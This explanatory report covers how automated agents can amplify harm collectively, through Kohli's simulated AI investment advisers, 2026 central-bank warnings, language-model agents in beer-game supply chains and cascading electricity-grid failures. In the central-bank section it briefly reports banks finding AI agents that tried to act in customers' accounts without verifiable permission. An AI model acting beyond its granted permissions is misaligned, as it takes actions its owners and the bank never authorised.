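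The crash on 6 May was a collective harm, although one participant was also careless. The selling program sped up because other firms' programs were trading with one another, so tests against a market that did not respond would have missed the problem. Some of the blame can still reasonably be placed on the program. The company that ran it had earlier taken more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts, using methods that took account of price and time, but the program took about 20 minutes. A price limit would probably have prevented the worst of the crash, just as a price ceiling would have stopped the Amazon booksellers.

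### Kohli's simulated advisers

Kohli simulates a market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. Each client has an agent that forms opinions about shares, checks the client's risk and trades. The agents are rule-based programs, not language models. The market has 20 large American companies, and Kohli draws their underlying returns from 8,312 days of real data from 1990 to 2022, resampled in blocks that average 20 days. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

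Half of the agents follow a volatility rule like the one in the first example and check it every day. Three in ten follow a drawdown rule, which halves a client's investment in shares after a loss of more than 15%. Agents update their opinions only when clients talk to them, and clients do so more often after a large market move.

The agents share opinions because they use the same few models. Kohli applies the effective-number formula described earlier and concludes that millions of clients would form opinions like about 2.0 independent investors. The calculation has three inputs. Ross and colleagues' estimate supplies the first, that 48% of the variation in the models' opinions is common to all of them. The second is the chance that two random clients use the same provider, which is 0.66 if clients choose as chatbot users did in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage. The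 third is Kohli's assumption that 40% of the variation in agents' opinions comes from the individual client. The effective number is then

1 / [(1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] ≈ 2.0.

Spreading clients over a very large number of equal providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5. The result is sensitive to the third input, for which there is little evidence. If 80% of the variation came from the client, the effective number would be about 6.

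Kohli's main measure of harm is the *tail loss*, a five-day market fall so large that the agents' own trading causes a bigger one only 1% of the time. The tail loss is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5% and 2.16% when they manage 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changes. Over ten simulated years, it is 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they manage 15% of the market, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would miss the risk.

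To measure the effect of the agents' speed, Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that works from identical opinions but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Tail losses under the AI agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as under the older advisers, depending on the share of the market they managed. These ratios are rough because each comes from three simulated histories. At a 5% share, for example, the ratio is 1.82 ± 0.79.

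Kohli also replayed real crises day by day with the agents added. The table shows results for agents managing 10% of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2020, Covid | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
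| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | Almost none |

The 2020 figure is the largest, at 858 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). In the slow decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point, but in 2020 they had no time to buy back. The replays assume that everyone else would have traded as they did, although a fall of 48% instead of 40% would surely have led some investors to trade differently. Real prices from 2020 also already include the effect of funds that followed volatility rules. The figure is therefore more useful for identifying which kinds of crisis agents might worsen than for forecasting how much worse they would make them.

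### Why more model providers barely helped

Using more model providers did not reduce the selling in Kohli's simulation, although it should if shared models make agents think alike. Moving from the current market shares to ten equal providers changed tail losses by +0.2%, with a margin of 5 percentage points either way. Changes to how the agents trade worked much better.

| Change | Effect on tail losses |
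|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| Opinions tailored much more to each client | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' trading on days of heavy one-sided trading | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The main reason is that an agent's opinions are mostly about which shares are better than others. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's. If a million agents agree, those two prices move a long way, but the market as a whole hardly moves. The same pattern occurred in August 2007. For the whole market to fall, agents have to sell nearly everything at once, and in the simulation the risk rules make them do so. Those rules use the same measure of volatility whichever company supplied the agent's model.

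A second reason depends on how Kohli's market sets prices. The effect of trading on a share's price grows with the square root of the backlog, which is the buying or selling that the market has yet to absorb. If agents sell one unit each of two shares with no backlog, both prices fall by √1, or 1%. Suppose instead that the agents' shared opinions have already created a backlog of four units of buying in the first share and four of selling in the second, so the first price is up 2% and the second is down 2%. Selling one unit of each leaves backlogs of three units of buying and five of selling. The first share is now up 1.73% and the second is down 2.24%, so the average has fallen by only 0.25%. The same selling therefore lowers the average price more when the shared opinions are removed.

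That second effect depends on how prices are assumed to respond to the backlog. When Kohli made prices respond in direct proportion to it, the apparent benefit of concentration became indistinguishable from zero. But concentration did not become harmful, so the finding that more providers barely help does not depend on this effect.

It does assume that agents rarely turn pessimistic about all shares together for reasons of their own. A language model that reads alarming news might well advise every client to leave the market. If only one company's model did so, having several providers would limit the damage. Kohli tested something similar by making agents too gloomy for five days. When the error affected only the dominant provider, with about 80% of clients, prices fell by up to 1.05%. When it affected one of ten equal providers, they fell by 0.19%. When it affected every provider, they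 fell by 1.2–1.3% however clients were distributed.

Kohli found that the best remedy depends on which rule the agents follow. When all agents followed volatility rules, varying the settings cut tail losses by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut them by 19%. When all followed drawdown rules, spreading trades cut tail losses by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference. According to Kohli, every agent sees the same volatility on the same day, so their sales can be separated only by making them respond differently. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss on different days, so varying that threshold adds little. Adding random noise to the agents' opinions to make them disagree made tail losses up to 12% worse and cost clients as much as 2.26% a year through needless trading.

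Most of the harm in Kohli's simulation appears to come from agents selling together in response to the same bad day, and relatively little from later rounds in which they respond to one another's sales. Kohli built an index to forecast tail losses from market volatility, the effect of trades on prices and the size of swings in the agents' combined trading, with an adjustment for the loop gain. Across 80 simulated markets not used to fit it, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail losses. It did just as well without the adjustment, because the estimated loop gain was small. Kohli also tested a harsher version in which prices responded in direct proportion to sales, all agents followed risk rules and they managed 20% of the market. Even then, the estimated gain reached only 0.06.

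The simulation may understate the later rounds, however, because it leaves out professional traders who might see the agents' sales coming and sell first. Such traders could also help by buying what the agents sell. Kohli acknowledges this gap and the lack of any large dataset on how AI agents trade for clients. The simulation also omits bonds, currencies and smaller companies, where a given sale can move prices further.

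### Agents that expect others to sell

In 2025, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann used a game-theoretic model, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others will do. According to Kohli's summary, they found that crises become faster and more severe, which they attribute to common data, speed and *strategic complementarities*, meaning that selling becomes more attractive the more others sell. A fund that expects a rush to sell would prefer to sell before the others do.

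Kohli's agents never reason like this. Each one sells when its own client's losses and the market's volatility trigger its rule. The difference matters most for the remedies. Suppose half of all agents will sell at a volatility of 1.5% and the other half at 2%. If the second group simply follows its rules, the sales come in two smaller waves. But if it can predict the first wave, it has a reason to sell before volatility reaches 1.5%, and varying the settings helps less. Similarly, an agent that expected prices to be much lower by the fifth day would have a reason not to spread its sale over five days.

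Kohli reports that the combined remedies had no measurable cost to clients when every agent adopted them. This result does not show how much one company could gain by selling at full speed while its competitors sold slowly. If the gain is large, the companies are in the same position as the farms that share a reservoir, and giving each of them good advice will not be enough.

### What central banks said in 2026

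Officials have become more specific about AI agents and somewhat more worried. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that AI models used by financial firms could threaten stability. One of the two dangers he identified was that trading agents built with deep learning could make markets brittle and highly correlated (Financial Institutions News, *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten *liquidity*, the ease with which investors can find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify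 market stress*).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described much the same mechanism as Kohli. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) warned that agents could worsen volatility in a crisis if they responded alike to the same triggers. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work could also explore whether markets need a way to stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Breeden's most immediate worry, however, was the growing ability of AI agents to carry out cyberattacks.

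The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, had a similar emphasis. Its committee wrote that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics", but the report's summary links these challenges to cyberattacks and operational failures, not to share prices. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives more of the committee's reasoning, which was that agents at different institutions might respond to the same information and speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended. This is close to the definition of a collective harm. The committee also judged that use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited.

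A survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October supports that judgement. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These percentages are an imperfect guide to the risk, since a few large firms could account for much of the trading in a market. An agent acting within set restrictions could also still sell automatically when volatility rises, which is all that Kohli's agents need to do.

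EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that customers' AI agents might move deposits at once if they detected a better interest rate elsewhere or signs that a bank was in trouble. Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) adds that Barr thought this could compress a bank run into minutes. He also warned that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data might respond similarly to news, but said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

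Bank runs can also create a selling loop. Withdrawals force a bank to sell assets, perhaps at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a reason to leave. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $20 billion in cash. If customers withdraw $2 billion a day, managers and regulators have ten days to borrow money or find a buyer for the bank. If AI agents withdraw $20 billion in ten minutes, managers and regulators have no time to do either. Deposit insurance removes the fear of loss for most ordinary customers, but it would not stop an agent from moving insured money to get a better rate. A run could happen without any agent making a mistake, because each would be looking after its owner's savings.

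Barr's other example, by contrast, is a problem with individual agents and the checks on them. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. A bank can deal with this one account at a time.

### A separate worry about AI shares

Many of the same officials were also warning in November 2026 that investors might be paying too much for shares in AI companies. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that AI investment posed risks to financial stability if markets overvalued the returns or profits came late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Overvalued AI shares would be a danger even if people placed every order by hand. Trading by AI agents is a separate danger that could affect shares in any industry.

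Falling prices can force funds to sell, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes sharp falls in AI shares after the US midterm elections, which some hedge funds made worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. Events in South Korea had also shown how trading by leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to multiply the daily return on shares, can amplify a fall. For example, a fund that has $100 million of investors' money and promises twice the daily return needs $200 million of exposure to shares. If prices fall by 5%, it loses $10 million, leaving $90 million of investors' money and $190 million of exposure. It must then cut its exposure by $10 million to get back to twice its investors' money.

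The Bank attributes both episodes to leverage and does not mention AI agents. The episodes are recent evidence that rule-based selling still deepens market falls, nearly 40 years after portfolio insurance, but they do not show how AI agents would trade in the same conditions.

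## How ordering systems amplify swings in supply chains

Firms in a supply chain also react to one another's reactions. A factory usually sees only its distributor's orders, which reflect both what shoppers buy and the distributor's guesses about the future. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that Procter & Gamble found more variation in distributors' orders for nappies than shoppers' purchases could explain. *The Bullwhip Effect* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues) credits the company's executives with naming this pattern. In the *bullwhip effect*, orders vary more than sales, and the variation grows at each step away from the customer. Suppliers then pay for overtime in some months and for idle machines and full warehouses in others.

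The evidence on modern AI comes from simulations. The real cases involve people and older planning software.

### Why sensible orders swing more than sales

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs a week, and half of any rise in sales carries over to the following week. Deliveries take two weeks, so the shop needs enough stock, on its shelves or on the way, to cover three weeks. One week it sells 110 packs. It now expects to sell 105, 102.5 and 101.25 packs in the next three weeks, which is 8.75 more than usual in total. It has to replace the 110 packs and add the 8.75, so it orders about 119. A rise of 10 in sales has led to a rise of about 19 in orders, although the shop's forecast is correct and no other order would serve it better.

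Lee and colleagues proved that when high sales in one period make high sales in the next more likely, a retailer that minimises its costs will place orders that vary more than its sales. This amplification grows with the delivery time. In this example, the variance of orders is 2.64 times the variance of sales. The wholesaler sees only the order for 119 packs, and it may treat that as a sign of higher demand and add more to its own order.

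Forecasting is one of four causes that Lee and colleagues identify, and none of them requires anyone to make a mistake.

| Cause | Why a sensible firm does it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from recent demand | High sales now suggest high sales later | Sharing shop sales with suppliers, faster delivery |
| Ordering in batches | One large order costs less to process and ship than many small ones | Cheaper ordering, delivery days spread across customers |
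| Changing prices | It pays to stock up during a promotion | Steady prices |
| Expecting a shortage | A supplier that is short of goods gives more to whoever orders more | Sharing out scarce goods by past sales |

The last cause resembles the problem of the ten farms. Suppose two shops each need 100 units, but the factory has only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 and the other orders 100, the first gets all 100 units it needs. If both order 200, each still gets 75, but the factory receives orders for 400 units when the shops need only 200. An ordering agent that serves its owner will inflate its order. General Motors avoided this by allocating scarce cars according to dealers' past sales, so dealers gained nothing by ordering more.

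### How much the swings grow

Many firms forecast demand by taking a plain average of sales over the last p periods. They multiply this average by the lead time L (the number of periods between placing an order and receiving it) to set a stock target, then order enough to reach it, counting goods already on the way as stock. Chen and colleagues calculated the least amplification this rule can produce in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000).

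Take L = 2 weeks and p = 5 weeks. If a shop sells 10 extra packs one week, its average rises by 2 and its target by 4, so it orders 14 extra packs. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the shop orders 4 fewer packs than it sells. Each extra unit of sales therefore adds 1 + L/p to one order and takes L/p off a later one. If sales in different weeks are independent, the ratio of order variance to sales variance is

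(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²,

which is 2.12 here. The ratio is exact for this simple rule. It is a lower bound if the firm also keeps a safety stock that it adjusts to its recent forecasting errors.

If the wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, it multiplies the variance by at least 2.12 again, and so on up the chain. If the shop instead shares its sales figures and every firm forecasts from them, the formula applies once for each firm, with L replaced by the total lead time down to the shop, which is eight weeks for the fourth firm.

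| Firm placing the order | Variance ratio, firms see only orders | Variance ratio, firms see shop sales |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Sharing sales data more than halves the variance of the factory's orders, but that variance is still 9.32 times the variance of sales, so the orders typically swing about three times as widely as sales. Each firm keeps revising its target, and because the factory's target covers eight weeks of demand, a small change in the weekly forecast changes that target a lot.

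Better forecasting can reduce the swings further. If all four firms averaged over 20 weeks instead of five, the ratio would be 1.22 at the shop and only 2.2 at the factory, even without shared data. But the firms would take longer to notice a real change in demand. Chen and colleagues found that when sales have no trend, a retailer whose forecasts allow for one places more variable orders than a retailer whose forecasts don't. An AI forecaster that mistook random variation in sales for a pattern could also send its owner's suppliers more variable orders.

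A shop that tested its own software would find only the ratio of 2.12, and it would have little reason to care because the supplier bears most of the cost.

### Language models play the beer game

Researchers have studied the bullwhip effect for decades with the *beer game*, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer every week. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players may not talk to each other. In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

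In 1989 John Sterman argued that orders swing in the beer distribution game because players forget beer they have ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues agreed that players do this, but replied that sensible forecasting could produce the same swings. Croson and Donohue later ran an experiment that removed all four causes Lee and colleagues had proposed, and the swings remained. Human error therefore contributes to the swings, and more careful software might remove its contribution.

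Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with language-model agents and ran each 25-week game 30 times. (David Simchi-Levi also worked on the formula above.)

| Model at all four firms | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as % of average |
|---|---|---|---|
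| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The researchers compared the models' results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Costs were 77% lower than the students' with Qwen-3 4B and 33% lower with GPT-5 mini. These percentages are approximate, because they imply different average costs for the students, about 6,900 and 5,900. An older model, GPT-4o mini, had roughly twice the students' costs until the researchers gave it help.

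Costs fell when a coordinator, an extra agent that saw the whole chain but placed no orders, told every firm the current customer demand. The reduction was 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the newer models did worse than with the current figure alone. Capping each firm's spending also cut costs by 25–41% for the three models other than Qwen, because it stopped agents from placing huge orders after running out of stock.

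*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), an earlier article by four of the same researchers, said that such agents "overcame the bullwhip effect". The later paper is more cautious. When customer demand was identical in every run, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, and the differences grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. Having each agent answer 10 or 100 times and use the most common order didn't help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and that the problem wasn't just chance errors in single answers.

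The training results may not be strong evidence of collective harm. One model trained on simulated games from all four positions produced the low costs in the last row of the table. When each firm trained a separate model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Long and colleagues conclude that firms can't coordinate by each pursuing a local objective. But the jointly trained model also got its best results when the researchers rewarded each position for its own costs. The clearest difference between the two methods is that joint training pooled the four firms' experience, so the separate models may have learned less well.

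Other models have amplified swings in demand far more. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) ran a similar four-firm game with three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer, and 13 to 179 times at the far end of the chain. The same ratios for a textbook ordering rule were about 6 and 41 when nothing disrupted supply. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39–60% of decisions and then ordered in bulk, although batching saved them no money. The experiment is good evidence that these models amplify swings in demand, but it does not reliably measure by how much, because each game lasted only 12 periods and repeating a game with the same customer demand changed the ratio at one firm by a factor of up to 17.

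### When every firm hears the same warning

Newer models have avoided the bullwhip effect in calm conditions. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, studied a supply chain that ran from a factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and then a retailer. In normal weather, all four models tested placed orders that varied less than customer demand at every firm. Unlike Amar's agents, these agents each knew the full distribution of customer demand, so they had little reason to treat a large order as new information about demand.

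The researchers then warned every firm on day 11 that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17. On day 15 they revised the chance to 70% or 30%. The table compares expected costs with and without the warnings. The port closed equally often in both cases.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Effect of warnings on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, only the importer stocks up a little | 593 | −8 |
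| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

The language models played just ten sequences of customer demand, so only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were clearly larger than chance would explain. But no model gained from the warnings on average, even when the port did close.

In most of these chains, the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. This can take goods away from the importer just before it loses its own supply. After a correct warning, the Sonnet importer had three times as many unfilled orders as it would have had without one. Simple rules produced the same conflict. The warnings raised costs by about 1 when only the importer added a buffer equal to the supply it expected to lose, but by 63 when all four firms followed that rule.

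Individual faults still explain much of Sonnet's result. Like Sterman's players, its agents took little account of goods already on order, and they kept ordering while the port was closed. Their losses were at least 4.6 times those under simple rules that reacted equally strongly to the warning. The agents had instructions to minimise the cost of the whole chain, so these were failures to coordinate on a shared goal. Firms that cared only about their own costs might compete harder for the importer's stock.

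### What AI could change

Faster ordering reduces swings when it shortens deliveries, but increases them when forecasts start to change much faster than goods can move. Suppose the shop in the earlier example switches from weekly to daily orders, but deliveries still take 14 days. If its software averages the last 35 days of sales, L/p is still 0.4 and the ratio stays at 2.12. If the software averages only the last five days, to respond quickly, the ratio rises to 22.3 at the first firm in the chain (assuming that sales on different days are independent).

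Rival firms that use the same forecasting software do not necessarily amplify swings further. Chen and colleagues showed that when many shops apply the averaging rule to their own sales, the ratio for their combined orders has the same lower bound as for one shop. The danger comes from a shared signal, such as a news report or a common forecast, which moves every shop's order in the same direction, like the correlated errors described earlier.

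A shared timetable has a similar effect, as Lee and colleagues calculated for batch orders. Say 100 shops each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders every fifth day. The supplier receives orders for an average of 1,000 units a day, however the shops schedule them. The standard deviation of daily orders is 30 units if the shops are spread evenly over the five days, 202 if they choose days at random and 2,000 if they all choose the same day. Lee and colleagues also describe factories where older automation caused this problem. The factories' planning software ran on a monthly cycle and sent out orders at almost the same time, so some suppliers received over 70% of a month's orders in its last week. AI agents that ordered a little every day would remove this bunching, unless the same news made them all buy at once.

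The riskiest case may be a rush to a spare supplier. For example, a fire might close a parts factory, and AI agents at ten manufacturers might find the same replacement within minutes. If each manufacturer needs 400 parts and the replacement can make only 1,000, every agent has a reason to inflate its order. The replacement can't use General Motors' solution because it has no past sales to these customers to go by. Even if no agent inflates its order, each might place the same order with two other suppliers, intending to cancel whichever arrive late. The three suppliers would then receive orders for 12,000 parts when the manufacturers need only 4,000. People also inflate and duplicate orders, but software can do it before any supplier has time to ask questions.

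In the closest experiment, *ShortageSim* (2025), language models played drug regulators, manufacturers and healthcare buyers. When the regulator issued alerts before confirming a shortage, buyers stockpiled more and the shortages were harder to resolve. Joo and colleagues report that stockpiling more than doubled while total supply barely changed. Early information usually helps reduce the bullwhip effect, but here it increased stockpiling.

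### Cisco and the shortages of 2020–2022

The networking equipment maker Cisco is the best-known real case involving software. Its sales fell by 30% as the technology boom ended, and the Los Angeles Times reported in 2001 that it had written off $2.5 billion in unsold stock (CFO magazine gives $2.25 billion). SupplyChainBrain's *Risky Business at Cisco Systems* blames forecasting software that could not adjust to actual demand. The operations researcher Erica Plambeck pointed to duplicate orders, which customers place with several sellers and later cancel. She told MHL News that Intel and other chipmakers considered their own data on advance orders irrelevant because they could not tell duplicates from real demand.

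Both explanations can be true, since software that treats duplicate orders as real will forecast too much demand. But customers placed the duplicates, one company's software misread them, and a collapse in demand would have hurt Cisco anyway. The case shows how distorted orders can cause errors in an automated forecast, but it is not an example of several automated systems amplifying one another.

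There appears to be no documented case of investigators tracing the shortages of 2020–2022 to ordering algorithms. The pandemic closed factories, delayed ships and abruptly changed what households bought, and these disruptions were enough to empty shelves on their own. Automated ordering may have made some shortages worse, but a supplier's order book would look much the same whether anxious managers or their software had inflated the orders. Separating the two would require records from several competing firms showing which orders software placed and what information it used. Cases involving language models would be even harder to find because, as Long and colleagues note, most firms that use these models in their supply chains have given them single, narrow tasks.

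## How failures spread through electricity grids

A failure can spread through an electricity grid in seconds, whereas a distorted order can take weeks to travel up a supply chain. Grid failures spread quickly because generators have to produce power at almost the moment customers use it, and automatic equipment disconnects lines, power stations and customers when conditions leave a permitted range. Grid operators and regulators investigate the worst failures and publish the results, so these cases are unusually well documented, but hardly any involve AI. Data centres have recently caused problems as users of electricity, but the evidence on AI agents that run parts of a grid comes from simulations and scenarios.

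### Five lines and the loss of one

Suppose five parallel lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 80 MW, the city receives 400 MW. When one line fails, its load moves to the other four, which then carry 100 MW each, their limit. But if each line carries 85 MW, the city receives 425 MW, and the loss of one line leaves the others with 106 MW each. When one of these overheats, safety equipment disconnects it. The last three must then carry 142 MW each, so they soon disconnect too and the city loses power.

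In general, if n equal lines of capacity C each carry a load L, the loss of one leaves a total load of nL on n − 1 lines. They survive if

nL / (n − 1) ≤ C, which means L ≤ C × (n − 1)/n.

The limit is 80% of capacity for five lines and 95% for 20. Nothing visible happens when a grid exceeds the limit. At 85 MW, for example, every line is still well below its capacity, and customers get all the power they want.

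Software that sells unused capacity can make a grid more vulnerable to failure. Suppose five power lines supply a city, each carrying 80 MW with a capacity of 100 MW. Five electricity traders share the lines, and each has an AI agent that books deliveries using data that show 20 MW unused on every line. If one agent sells the city an extra 5 MW, the load rises to only 81 MW a line, but the loss of any line would now overload the other four. An agent trained on data from a year without a line failure could learn that such sales are profitable, but those data wouldn't show the risk.

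Grid operators guard against this with the *N−1 rule*, under which the grid must survive the loss of any single component. An operator who applied it here would not let the traders sell more than 400 MW. The rule depends on the operator knowing the true loads, and it doesn't cover a second disturbance that arrives before anyone has restored the margin. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire disabled a 400-kilovolt (kV) line in the Czech Republic. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, generation then dropped unexpectedly, and a couple of minutes after the line failed, other parts of the grid were increasingly overloaded.

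Operators can stop a cascade early by disconnecting a small share of customers. With 85 MW on each line, an operator who disconnected 25 MW of customers straight after the first failure would have kept the other 400 MW supplied. Real grids are harder to manage because power doesn't divide equally among lines, so some reach their limits long before the average line does.

### August 2003: operators without alarms

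On 14 August 2003, a power station in Ohio shut down unexpectedly, and trees short-circuited three high-capacity lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, the loss of another line, Sammis-Star, then overloaded neighbouring lines. The blackout spread across eight US states and into Canada.

FirstEnergy's staff did not know that their alarm software had stopped working. The Register (2004) reported that the software's maker, GE Energy, took about eight weeks to find the bug. Two processes had gained permission to change the same data at the same time, which could happen only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers had to slow the program down to reproduce the failure.

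The program was ordinary software, not AI, and it did not disconnect anything. Its failure left people unaware of the growing overloads, so nobody took the equivalent of the 25 MW step. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the official investigation concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by people and organisations. The blackout was a real cascade, but it is a poor example of collective harm because investigators could trace so much of it to one company.

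### Networks that need each other

Operators control a grid through computers, which themselves need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul, 2009) analyses failures in two networks that depend on each other. One example is a network of power stations and a network of control servers, each with random links. Each station is paired with one server, and neither works without the other. A station keeps working only if it stays connected to the main cluster of stations and its server stays connected to the main cluster of servers.

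Let k be the average number of links per station or server, and x the share that still work. In a single network, x = 1 − e^(−kx), which is the chance that at least one link leads to the main cluster. In the linked networks, both partners have to pass this test, so

x = (1 − e^(−kx))².

The first equation, for a single network, has a solution above zero whenever k is greater than 1. The second, for linked networks, has one only when k is greater than about 2.45. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as k falls towards 1, but the linked networks drop suddenly from 51% working to none when k falls below about 2.45.

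A single network with an average of four links per member keeps a main cluster until 75% of its members have failed at random. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after about 39% of the members of one have failed. Networks with a few very well-connected hubs usually cope better with random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for linked networks. This is probably because a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner. A follow-up paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which one failed power station leads to a blackout of more than half the system.

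These theoretical models assume that a station fails as soon as it loses its server. Real control rooms have batteries, and many power stations can run for a while without instructions. The usual real example is Italy's blackout of September 2003. Darius and colleagues write that failures passed from the grid to the communication system and made the cascade worse. But ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) gives a simpler explanation for the fall in frequency, which is that Italy had lost its connection to the rest of Europe and was using more power than it generated.

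The evidence that lost communications delay recovery is firmer. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that voice communications failed at local network companies and power plants after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and that this slowed the return of power. The national grid operators' own systems kept working.

### 315,000 solar systems and one number

Devices that don't communicate can still fail together if they share a setting. Europe's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which rises when generators produce more than customers use. German rules once required solar systems on local networks to disconnect immediately at 50.2 Hz. This made sense for a single system, because disconnecting reduced the surplus. Frequency limits also help stop generators from keeping a line live after it is cut off from the main grid, when people might be working on it.

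ENTSO-E found that by 2012, about 14,000 MW of German solar capacity would disconnect if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) treats a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation as the upper end of normal events. On a very sunny day, losing all 14,000 MW could have instantly turned a surplus of 5,000 MW into a shortage of 9,000 MW. If the solar systems had then reconnected simultaneously once the frequency fell, they could have created a new surplus and disconnected again. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the equipment testing and certification company DNV, calls this the "yo-yo effect". DNV notes that testing a single *inverter*, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, could not have revealed the problem.

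No blackout happened this way. The closest case was on 4 November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in one of them rose above 50.2 Hz. Wind farms that disconnected and reconnected automatically brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E wrote in 2012 that, because solar power had grown, the same event would by then have caused a total blackout. The 2006 split happened at about ten at night, when solar panels produce no power, so this can be true only of a similar split in daylight.

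The Bundesregierung's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), a German federal ordinance, required network companies to change the settings of existing systems above 10 kilowatts. Where possible, inverters had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Those that could not received one of 16 switch-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, spread evenly across the capacity in each region, and had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting. If 8,000 MW had received such settings, it would have switched off in steps of 500 MW rather than all at once.

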